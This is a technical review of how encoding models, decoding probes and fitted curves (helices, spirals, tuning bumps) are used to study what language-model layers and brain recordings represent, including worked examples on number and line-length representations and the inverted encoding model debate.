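### Which frames were held out

Shen and colleagues describe their split as random, with each reader represented in the same proportion in the fitting and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept whole utterances together or assigned each frame separately. If they assigned frames separately, almost every test frame comes from an utterance that also has frames in the fitting set. For a test frame from a 15-frame utterance, the probability that the other 14 frames are all in the test set too is about 0.2¹⁴, or less than one in a billion.

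Such leakage can inflate a score, but its effect here would probably be limited. The model can exploit it only if the features identify which utterance a frame belongs to. Apart from the reader's identity, only the sentence's length and total tree depth stay constant throughout an utterance, and a linear model can exploit little leakage from those two numbers.

The speaker set's contribution applies only to readers in the fitting data, because each reader's column gets its weights from that reader's frames. It may also include the effects of anything else that stays the same across one person's recordings, such as the microphone or the room.

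### A network whose variables are all known

Cagnetta and Acevedo generated each artificial sentence from a tree. They started with one of 32 symbols at the root and used a rule to replace it with a pair of symbols. They then replaced each new symbol in the same way, and after five rounds they had a sentence of 32 symbols, or tokens. Every symbol has eight possible rules at each level, and no two symbols at the same level can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole tree from the sentence. The tree has 63 nodes, of which 32 are the tokens and 31 are hidden nodes above them. Each hidden node in the lowest row governs two tokens, each one in the next row governs four, and the root governs all 32.

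The researchers trained a five-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each token from the ones before it. After about 268 million training sentences, its predictions were almost as good as the rules allow. The researchers then used a regression to predict the 768 activations at each layer and position from all 63 nodes at once. Each node is represented by 32 columns, one for each symbol it could be, for 2,016 in total. The regression learns a vector of 768 weights for each column, and the researchers call a node's 32 vectors its code. The predicted activations are the sum of 63 vectors, one from each node's code.

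The strength of a code is its variance as a share of the total variance at that layer and position. Unique variance counts only the part of a node's contribution that the other nodes can't replace, so it is never larger than strength and is often smaller when nodes are correlated.

The researchers fitted the regression by ordinary least squares on 262,144 sentences and evaluated it on 65,536 held-out sentences, with both sets drawn independently of the network's training data. With this many sentences, a node unrelated to the activations appears to account for only about 0.01% of the unexplained variance. As a further check on weak codes, they reported only strengths that changed by less than a factor of two when the number of fitting sentences quadrupled, because strength due to pure noise should fall by three quarters.

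### What each layer encodes

In layer 1, the strongest code at odd positions is for the token just read. Each even position completes a pair, and the strongest code there is for that pair's parent. The first two tokens can form 256 pairs, and eight pairs share each of the 32 possible parents. At position 2, the parent's code has a strength of 99.1%, so pairs with the same parent produce almost the same activations. The network has discarded the difference between these pairs, which doesn't affect the rest of the sentence.

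The next layers do the same for longer stretches. Layer 2 encodes the node that governs the first four tokens with a strength of 99.1% at position 4, and layer 3 encodes the node that governs the first eight with a strength of 82.5% at position 8. In layer 3, the strength then falls to 71% at position 9 and 42% at position 10, and the layer stops encoding the node at position 16, when the stretch governed by the node's parent is complete. The pattern is less clear in higher layers. Layer 4 encodes the node that governs the first 16 tokens with a strength of only 7.5% at position 16.

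Layer 5 encodes more about what comes next. At position 30, the parent of the next two tokens has a strength of 51%, compared with about 8% for the parent of the pair just completed. The network hasn't received the next two tokens yet, so its code for their parent can only reflect a prediction.

The variance that the regression leaves unexplained tends to grow from layer to layer, most strikingly at position 3:

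| Layer | Current token | Parent of tokens 1 and 2 | Unexplained by all 63 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 48.6% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 20.2% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 67.1% |

The 63 nodes include every token in the network's input, so the regression isn't missing any variables. But it adds up a separate contribution from each node, so it can't reproduce an activation that depends on two nodes in combination. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. The two flips together determine the activation, but neither predicts it alone, and no sum of one number for each flip predicts it either. The fourth token depends on the third token in combination with the first two, which may be why so much of the last layer's variance at position 3 depends on combinations of nodes.

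Part of the variance left unexplained in the speech networks may come from variables that Shen and colleagues didn't include, and part from combinations of the ones they did. A ridge regression on separate sets of features can't separate these two sources.

### Correlated nodes and random layers

Nodes in the tree are correlated, which can make decoding scores misleading. Suppose a layer's activations depend only on the first token. Some parents produce that token more often than others, so the token is evidence about its parent, and a decoding probe for the parent will score above zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that decoding probes had an R² of 0.11 to 0.23 for a parent wherever the layer encoded its children. An encoding model with the parent as its only variable would have the same problem.

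The joint regression avoids this mistake because the parent gets a code only for what it predicts beyond all the other nodes, which in this example is nothing. But this depends on having the complete list, which researchers studying real speech or text never have.

Decoding scores and code strengths differ partly because of correlation, but also because a probe can read a weak code that has its own directions in activation space. In layer 3, a probe could read the node that governs the first eight tokens almost perfectly, with an R² of about 1, even where that node's code accounted for less than about 10% of the variance.

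Cagnetta and Acevedo also warn that a probe can succeed on a layer with random weights. Only 32 inputs are possible up to position 1 and 256 up to position 2, both fewer than the layer's 768 activations. If a random layer gives each of these inputs a different set of activations, a linear probe can recover any property of the input, including its hidden nodes. At later positions, a random layer still mixes the tokens into hundreds of combinations, from which a probe can recover part of any variable. The researchers therefore report code strengths and use decoding only for cross-checks.

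Code strengths can also be uninformative. At position 1 the activations can depend only on the first token, so that token's code has a strength of 100% in every layer, as it would in a random network. The result at position 2 is more informative, because a random layer would not be expected to produce similar activations for eight different pairs. These findings all come from one set of rules and one training run.

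### Pretrained language models

Nobody knows the full list of variables behind ordinary text, so studies of pretrained language models have measured narrower quantities. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined six pretrained networks using words that can belong to more than one class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged each word's activations over many contexts, separately for each class, and split the averages into parts for the word, the class and the specific combination of the two. All six networks had a combination-specific part, which grew from layer to layer.

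Houghton and colleagues report the size of each part as a share of the variation among these averages. These shares overstate how much of a layer the word and its class explain, because averaging had already removed most of the variation between contexts. To limit the effect of noise, they computed each part twice, on separate halves of the data, and counted only what the halves had in common. This method doesn't give a held-out R².

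A purely additive regression misses the variance specific to the combination of word and class. That variance need not reflect anything special about the combination in the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class had strictly separate effects. Networks with a nonlinear layer often still developed a small component specific to the combination, which purely linear networks could not do.

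One way to include the effects of combinations of variables in the explained variance is to average the activations separately for each combination. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups activations by the task a transformer is performing and the current token, then measures the variance left within each group. Little remains late in the context, so the task and current token together explain most of the variance there.

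*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's activation vector as a sum of learned features, only some of which are active for any one input. Each input sentence requires the model to work out which of the people mentioned receives something. At the point where the model has to give the name, the full autoencoder reproduced 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the 15 features interpreted as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%. Neither figure measures prediction from a variable in the world, because the autoencoder computes its features from the activations. The gap between the figures does show that much of the activity can remain unlabeled even when a second network reconstructs nearly all of it.

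de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked at single units in 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They took linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. For each feature, they found the unit that correlated with it most strongly on the fitting data and measured the correlation again on held-out examples. They then rotated the layer's axes at random and repeated the search. The correlations fell for all five groups of features, so single units match these features better than random directions do.

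This would not have shown up in a pooled R² for the layer, because rotation leaves that R² unchanged. But the original axes have only a small advantage. When de Varda and colleagues matched the units of one language model to those of another in the same way, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to only about 7% of a unit's variance.

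## Do language models encode numbers and positions along predictable curves?

An encoding model with a separate column for every value of a variable can fit any tuning curve, so its score shows that the activations depend on the variable, but not what form the dependence takes. A stronger test uses a short formula that must predict the whole activation vector for every value, including values left out of the fitting. As the value changes, the predicted vector traces a curve through activation space.

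### A helix for the numbers from 0 to 99

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted such a formula to three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models solved problems such as 23 + 45, with both numbers between 0 and 99.

Two patterns in GPT-J's early activations suggested the formula. The leading principal component rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 repeats whenever the last digit does, and one with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because we write numbers in base 10. The formula is

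h(a) ≈ C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where h(a) is the activation vector on the token for the number a, B(a) is a list of nine basis values, and C is a table of weights with nine columns and one row per unit. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction. With four periods, there are four circles that share one straight term.

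Take the number 23. Dividing by 2 gives 11.5 turns of the first circle, which ends half a turn from the start, so the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0. Dividing by 5 gives 4.6 turns, by 10 gives 2.3, and by 100 gives 0.23. The full list is

B(23) = [23, −1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, −0.31, 0.95, 0.13, 0.99]

The two numbers have the same last digit, so for 33 only the first value and the last two change, to 33, −0.48 and 0.88. The sine for a period of 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values vary.

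To fit the weights, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced each layer's activations to 100 principal components, predicted those components from B(a) by linear regression, and converted the predictions back to the layer's original axes. These models process text from left to right, so with a fixed prompt the activations on the first number don't depend on the second number. The fit therefore uses 100 distinct vectors, one per number. Since each number fully determines its vector, any error comes from the form of the formula.

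### Patching the predicted vector into the network

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by changing the network's activations. For example, they might give the network 61 + 45, replace the activation vector on 61 in one layer with the vector the formula predicts for 23, and measure how much the logit for 68, the answer to 23 + 45, rises. A logit is the score a network computes for each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems, all of which the network could solve.

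They compared the helix with the real vector for the same number and with three other approximations. The circle fit omits the straight term. The polynomial replaces the waves with powers of the number, up to the ninth. The principal-component version keeps only the nine leading components of the real vector. The table gives the rise in GPT-J's logit at each method's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from the real vector. The percentages mean less for the remainder task, where the real vector raised the logit by only 0.98, compared with 5.48 to 8.34 in the other tasks.

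| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Circle | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

On addition problems, the helix has 86% of the real vector's effect, while a polynomial with the same number of terms has only 37%. The principal components are a stricter comparison because they capture at least as much of the variance between numbers as any nine-term formula could. The helix still has a larger effect on the answer than they do, so the network's addition must depend heavily on directions that account for relatively little variance.

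The researchers ran two controls for overfitting. When they fitted the formula to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, the helix and the circle still did better than the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, patching in the result did not restore the answer, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement of the vectors. The split is a fairly easy test, though, because most held-out numbers have close neighbours in the fitting data and the researchers had chosen the periods after looking at all the numbers.

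The helix does worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The answer to the last problem is simply a, yet the helix has only 68% of the real vector's effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain further structure that the helix misses. They are more confident about addition, where removing the helix's directions from a layer did about as much harm as removing the layer's whole vector for the number.

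The formula may also fail beyond 99. In GPT-J, the leading principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the network represents three-digit numbers differently.

A network could in principle add numbers along a straight line, without any circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number vectors and obtained an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, and exact addition needs errors below 0.5. The researchers suggest that the circles guard against such errors.

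### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, but its input tokens don't come with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and used the number of characters since the last line break as their candidate variable.

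A linear decoding probe predicted the character count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but this does not establish that the activations move along a straight line as the count rises. To see how the network represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activation at every count and found ten features with smooth tuning curves that peaked at different counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active together.

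The tuning curves widen along the line, so features that peak later respond to a larger range of counts. Neurons that respond to number in animals often show the same widening. This widening affects how well an encoding model with equally spaced bumps can fit. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with similar ranges, so the ranges are less likely to be an accident of one crosscoder. Some features also depend on the width of the line. Three features covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one responded more on long lines, and one responded more near the end of a line.

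The researchers then averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of the variance among them (not of the layer's total variance). The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' own vectors. A set of sine and cosine waves also fits the curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. The waves can't reproduce the widening, because each has the same period all along the line.

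Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very crowded or spread over an enormous range of activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only six dimensions still keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. Because of the bending, the vectors for two counts become less similar as the counts move apart, then point in partly opposite directions, then become somewhat similar again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation without language, where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. A rippled curve can therefore arise whenever a network packs many ordered values into a few dimensions.

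To test whether the curve affects line-break predictions, the researchers removed its leading directions from an early layer. The network's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. They also edited the network's representation of the count in a sentence where the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line. They subtracted the average vector for 42, the number of characters in the line, and added the average vector for another count. This changed whether the network predicted a line break, even when they limited the edit to the six dimensions.

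The curved shape also makes it easy to compare the count with the line's width, which the network represents on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the vectors match when the count is slightly below the width. A match indicates that the end of the line is near. A single head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the network combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

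### Finding the function that is missing

These encoding models depend on choosing the right variable, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't do at first. They began by probing for quantities such as a mixture of token position and line width, and made little progress. They separated the character count from the line width only after the crosscoder features suggested both variables.

Researchers can also find a missing variable by examining what a regression fails to explain. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call their version of this method "explanation via regression". The researcher chooses some functions of the input, predicts the activation vectors from them, and looks for a pattern in the errors. Any pattern suggests another function to add.

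Suppose the prompts have the form "Two days after Monday is", with every combination of seven starting days and seven intervals. Suppose the network places the answer on a circle, so some activations follow cos(2π(s + d)/7), where s is the starting day and d is the interval. This cosine averages to zero over the seven intervals for any fixed starting day, and over the seven starting days for any fixed interval. A regression with one column for each starting day and one for each interval therefore explains none of it, and the whole circle remains in the errors. If the researcher plots the leading principal components of the errors and labels each point with the correct answer, the seven days appear in order around a circle. The next regression can then include the sine and cosine of the answer.

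The researcher has to score the new function on fresh data, ideally with some combinations of day and interval held out, because a formula for the answer should predict combinations that were not used to fit it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly added a function of the answer, modelling the activations on the final token of an addition problem with helices for both numbers and for their sum. In some layers of GPT-J, patching in the helix for the sum worked better than patching in 27 principal components, although the helix had only nine terms. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which may use other methods of addition as well.

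### Periodic waves in the frequency of numbers

If text contains periodic patterns, a network may copy them without learning anything useful about numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that language models assign to number tokens at the input. They found strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every pretrained model they tested, including models that aren't transformers and older word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. The same patterns appeared in counts of how often each number occurred in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

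A wave with a period of 10 shows that the average vector differs between last digits, but numbers with the same last digit may still be far apart. Suppose a single activation equals the number itself. Numbers ending in 3 have an average activation one higher than numbers ending in 2, yet a linear classifier can hardly identify the last digit, because numbers with different endings are interleaved along the line. If the activation instead equals the last digit plus a thousandth of the number of tens, the averages differ by the same amount, so the waves with a period of 10 and its fractions have the same total strength. But now all the numbers ending in 3 lie close together, and a linear classifier can pick them out perfectly. Fu and colleagues proved that this total strength can be arbitrarily large while no linear classifier does meaningfully better than chance.

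They also found this difference in real networks. They trained several designs, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then scored linear probes for the last digit from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The probes scored 85 on a transformer. They scored close to 0 on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, even though the LSTM's waves with a period of 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

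Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out what the transformer had learned from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between texts, which broke the link between each number and the words around it, the score fell to 29. The score was 45 when each training sequence contained only one number, and 77 when each could contain up to eight. The frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but grouping numbers by their last digit requires information about which words and other numbers they appear with.

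Besides the text, a model's architecture and training task affect whether it learns the grouping. The LSTM learned it once Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry a layer's input directly past that layer. Transformers trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits also learned it almost perfectly. Each token covered up to three digits, so the models had to work out each part of a long sum separately, keeping the remainder after dividing by 1,000. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the waves depended on the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

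These results weaken any argument that infers a method of arithmetic from a periodic pattern alone. Periodic activations could have come from how often different numbers appear in text, so the evidence that GPT-J uses its helix for addition comes from the patching.

### Circles and ripples from words that occur together

For months and years, there is a mathematical account of how text produces the curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how strongly two months are associated in text depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics must follow sine and cosine waves. If the association fades exponentially with distance, the amplitude of a wave is

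√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is the distance over which the association fades and k is the wave's frequency. Slow waves are therefore the strongest. When σk is large, a wave with twice the frequency has about half the amplitude. The months repeat every year, so the slowest pair of waves places them on a circle and faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

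When the researchers removed all the associations between pairs of months from the statistics, the resulting embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with the months preserve information about the order. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

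The proof covers only word embeddings, but language models adjust their vectors to the context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became more regular from one layer to the next. The exponential form also can't explain why waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out in number vectors, because under that form, a wave's strength declines steadily as its frequency rises.

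### A spiral for the position of a speech sound

A network's encoding of position in a sequence can also follow a curve when the training data are random. Earlier work proposed that in networks trained on random sequences, each new item adds a vector to the network's internal state. The vector's direction would identify the item and its length would identify the position, with later items adding shorter vectors. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a small LSTM trained to repeat English words, given as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds).

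The vector added for each phoneme did get shorter from one position to the next, but it also changed direction. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which the vector shrinks exponentially towards a minimum length while it rotates at a steady rate. For example, suppose a phoneme adds (1, 0) to a pair of activations at one position. If each step halves the vector's length and turns it by 30 degrees, the phoneme adds (0.43, 0.25) at the next position.

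They tested the formulas by editing the network's state after it had read a word. Each edit was meant to swap one phoneme for another at a chosen position, and it counted as a success only if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral succeeded 72% of the time and the earlier formula 63%. When it turned an invented word into a real one, the rates were 93% and 90%. Most of the spiral's advantage came from late positions, where the vectors are short and differ little in length. The spiral has fewer parameters than the earlier formula, so extra flexibility can't explain the result.

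English still influences the code, since the spiral formula works less well for sequences unlike those the network has learned. When Momeni and colleagues excluded invented words with three-phoneme combinations absent from the training words, the formula's success rate rose from 72% to 87%. All of these results come from a single network whose encoder has one hidden layer of 128 units.

The researchers also looked for the spiral in recordings from electrodes on the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. Later in a word, activity changed less from one phoneme to the next, as expected from a spiral, and this remained broadly true when they compared phonemes that were about equally predictable. They couldn't test the rotation because that would require many more repetitions of the same phonemes at different positions.

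## How does the width of tuning change the result?

One unit in a layer might respond only to numbers between 48 and 52, while another responds to everything from 20 to 80. Even if the number exactly determines both activations, the same encoding model, fitted to the same sentences, may predict the second unit well and the first poorly. The result depends on two widths. The tuning width, σ, is the range of the variable over which a unit responds, and is a property of the network. The experimenter chooses the basis width, s, which limits how sharply the predicted curve can rise and fall.

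### A bell curve that a straight line can't find

Suppose a variable x takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and a unit's activation is exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2σ²). This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a height of 1 at x = 0.5, about 0.61 at a distance of σ from the centre, and about 0.14 at 2σ. Although x completely determines the activation, a straight line fitted to predict the activation from x has an R² of 0. The activation rises to the left of the centre and falls by the same amount to the right, so the best-fitting line is flat.

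A set of bumps can fit the curve if enough samples fall near the peak. A fraction 2σ of all values lies within one tuning width of the centre, so 200 samples would include about 40 in that range if σ is 0.1, but only about 4 if σ is 0.01. When σ is 0.01, about 188 of the 200 samples lie more than three widths away, where the activation is close to zero, so the other dozen provide nearly all the information about the curve. Small test sets have the same problem. At this σ, a test set of 50 examples has a 36% chance of containing none within one width of the centre.

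### Too broad and too narrow a basis

The simplest basis functions are boxes, each equal to 1 inside one interval and 0 elsewhere. Without a penalty, the weight on a box is the average activation of the fitting samples inside it. Suppose we divide the range into equal boxes and share 200 fitting samples equally among them. Suppose also that other properties of the input add as much variance to each unit as x does, so that no function of x can have an R² above 0.5. The expected held-out R² is then:

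| Number of boxes | Samples per box | Unit with σ = 0.1 | Unit with σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With five boxes, the average in the box containing the narrow unit's peak is only about an eighth as high as the peak, so the model misses most of the tuning. With 100 boxes, each weight is an average of only two samples, so it includes a lot of variation unrelated to x. This lowers the broad unit's score by almost half. The narrow unit scores highest with 50 boxes, because the finer detail from 100 boxes doesn't make up for the less accurate averages.

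The variable x accounts for half the variance in both the broad unit and the narrow one, but a researcher who used five boxes throughout might conclude that x matters about eight times as much to the broad unit.

Ridge regression adds to this bias because it shrinks the weights of narrow bumps more. Suppose a model contains a single Gaussian bump that matches a unit's tuning curve exactly, and no constant term. The correct weight is 1, but ridge regression gives A/(A + λ), where A is the sum of the bump's squared values over the fitting samples. For n evenly spread samples and a bump of width s, A is about ns√π. With 200 samples, A is about 35 for a width of 0.1 and 3.5 for a width of 0.01. A penalty of λ = 10 reduces the broad bump's weight to 0.78 and the narrow bump's to 0.26.

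A single penalty for the whole layer, chosen by the average score, may suit the broadly tuned units but flatten the predicted peaks of the narrowly tuned ones. Making the narrow bumps taller would equalise the shrinkage, but their weights would still depend on very few samples. Broad bumps are a poor substitute for narrow ones. A dense row of them can form a narrow peak if large positive and negative weights cancel on either side of it, but the penalty suppresses those large weights.

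### How quickly the activations change with the variable

Tuning width also determines how much the activations for one value reveal about the activations for another. Suppose a layer has many units with the same tuning width σ, and their centres c lie close together at equal distances along the variable. To compare the layer's activations for two values x and x′, we multiply the two activations of each unit and add up the products:

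Σ exp(−[(x − c)² + (x′ − c)²]/2σ²)

Let d be the distance between x and x′, and m their midpoint. The expression in square brackets equals 2(c − m)² + d²/2, so the sum becomes

exp(−d²/4σ²) × Σ exp(−(c − m)²/σ²)

The second factor sums a bell curve over all the centres. Because the centres are dense and evenly spaced, the sum is nearly the same wherever the midpoint lies, except near the ends of the range. The similarity is therefore proportional to exp(−d²/4σ²). Relative to its peak at d = 0, the similarity is 0.78 when the two values are one tuning width apart, 0.37 at two widths, 0.11 at three and 0.02 at four.

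Pairs of values more than about four tuning widths apart are all almost equally dissimilar. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe this saturation for neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge. With narrow tuning, orientations 30 degrees apart might activate entirely different neurons, which would make them as far apart in activation space as orientations 90 degrees apart. With broad tuning, the activations for all orientations lie close to a circle, and most of the variance falls along two principal components.

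Narrow tuning makes small changes in a single variable easier to detect. Kriegeskorte and Wei calculate that doubling the tuning width doubles the number of neurons that respond to a given value but halves the slope of each tuning curve. Sensitivity depends on the squared slopes, so each neuron contributes a quarter as much and the total falls by half. For a position on a plane, doubling the width quadruples the number of responding neurons, which cancels the loss per neuron.

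An encoding model needs more columns to describe narrower tuning. For a variable on a circle of length 1, if the tuning width σ is 0.1, four principal components contain about 97% of the variance in the tuned activations, and the sines and cosines of the two slowest waves capture them. If σ is 0.01, it takes 44 components to reach 95%. A researcher who fits only a few slow waves will therefore capture most of the variance when σ is 0.1 but very little when it is 0.01.

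### When the withheld range is wider than the tuning

A random split usually leaves fitting examples close to every test value. With 1,000 examples and a fifth held out, neighbouring fitting values are about 0.00125 apart on average, an eighth of the narrow unit's width. If only x affects the unit, a model with suitable bumps will score close to 1.

Suppose the researcher instead withholds every example with x between 0.4 and 0.6. The nearest fitting values are now ten tuning widths from the narrow unit's centre, where its activation is about 2 × 10⁻²². In the fitting data, this unit looks the same as one that never responds, so the fitted model predicts zero throughout the gap. The unit's average activation there is actually 0.125, so the held-out R² is −0.22. A perfectly encoded variable fails the test. A better fitting method would not help, because the fitting data contain no usable information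 about where in the gap the unit responds.

The similarity formula shows how far a model can interpolate. The output of a decoding probe fitted by ridge regression depends on how similar a new activation vector is to the vectors used for fitting. At four tuning widths from the nearest fitting example, the similarity falls to 2%, and the probe usually returns little more than its constant term. The same formula applies to an encoding model built from a dense row of Gaussian bumps, with the basis width s in place of σ, so data at one value of x affect the model's predictions only within a few basis widths.

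A basis that is too narrow can therefore fail in a gap even when the unit's curve is smooth. The broad unit, with σ = 0.1, has an activation of 0.61 at both edges of the gap and is clearly rising towards the middle. But if s is 0.01, the bumps in the middle of the gap have no fitting data, so ridge regression leaves their weights at zero and the prediction there is the unit's average over the fitting data, about 0.10. Predicting that average throughout the gap would give an R² of about −39.

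Researchers can check for this by withholding gaps of several sizes. If the variable is encoded with narrow tuning, the score should be high for small gaps and fall for gaps more than a few tuning widths across. The similarity between the middle of a gap and the nearest value used for fitting is 0.37 when the gap is four tuning widths across and 0.02 when it is eight. If the score is low even for the smallest gaps, the gap doesn't explain the low score.

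### The dispute over inverted encoding models

Neuroscientists have argued about basis width because they want to learn how neurons are tuned, but an fMRI voxel combines the responses of many neurons. An inverted encoding model seems to offer a way to recover that tuning. The experimenter assumes a small set of channels, which are basis functions shaped like the tuning curves of neurons, and fits each voxel's response as a weighted sum of them. The experimenter then keeps the weights fixed and uses a second regression to estimate the channel responses that best account for a new pattern of voxel responses. The experimenter shifts these estimates so that the true stimulus is always in the centre and averages them over trials, which produces a curve that looks like a tuning curve.

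In *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width*, Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017) tested whether the width of the recovered curve reflects the width of the neurons' tuning. Recordings from animals had shown that neurons in the primary visual cortex keep the same tuning width for orientation when a pattern's contrast falls. Six people looked at striped patterns in eight orientations, at 80% or 20% contrast. The recovered curve's half-width at half its height was 25.6 degrees at high contrast and 42.0 degrees at low contrast.

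Liu and colleagues then simulated 100 voxels whose neurons had a fixed tuning width. After adjusting the noise until the simulation matched the high-contrast curve, they reduced all the neurons' responses by 42.2%, the drop they had measured in the scanner, and changed nothing else. The recovered curve broadened to about the width they had found in people, so weaker responses with the same noise were enough to produce the apparent change in tuning.

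Reducing the noise doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, as the noise fell, the recovered width moved closer to the width of the assumed channels, however wide the neurons' tuning was. Comparing only conditions that the model fits equally well doesn't help either, because broader neural tuning itself makes the fit worse.

Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, agreed that the method can't reveal the tuning of single neurons, but said it was never meant to. They saw it as a way to compare how well whole populations represent a stimulus under different conditions. They also criticised fitting a separate model at each contrast, because a difference could then come from either the fitted weights or the new responses. They recommended using one fixed model for all conditions, but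 accepted that the curve might still broaden at low contrast.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, answered with an algebraic argument. Let C be a table of channel values, with one row per stimulus and one column per channel, and let W be the least-squares weights. Multiplying C by any invertible matrix P gives new channels, CP, and changes the fitted weights to P⁻¹W. The predicted responses don't change, even for stimuli that were not in the fitting data, because CPP⁻¹W = CW. But the recovered channel responses are multiplied by P. Gardner and Liu chose a P that gave every channel two peaks. When noise was low, the recovered curve also had two peaks, although every simulated neuron's tuning curve had only one.

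In a second reply, *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) argued that a result isn't arbitrary if the researcher reports the channels and interprets the curve in terms of them. They simulated two conditions, one with responses 1.8 times as large as the other, and recovered the larger response with both one-peaked and two-peaked channels. This supports comparing response sizes under a fixed model, but not treating the recovered width as a measure of neural tuning. Because they added the noise before multiplying the responses, both conditions had the same signal-to-noise ratio, so the simulation didn't test the problem that Liu and colleagues had found.

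This objection mostly doesn't apply to ordinary encoding models. Their predicted tuning curve, CW, stays the same when the channels change from C to CP. Only the individual weights and the inverted channel responses change. Plotting the predicted curve is therefore safer than interpreting the weight on a particular bump. The predicted curve stays the same under least squares, but generally not with a ridge penalty. It can also differ between sets of basis functions that can build different curves, such as a straight line and a row of bumps, which held-out prediction can distinguish.

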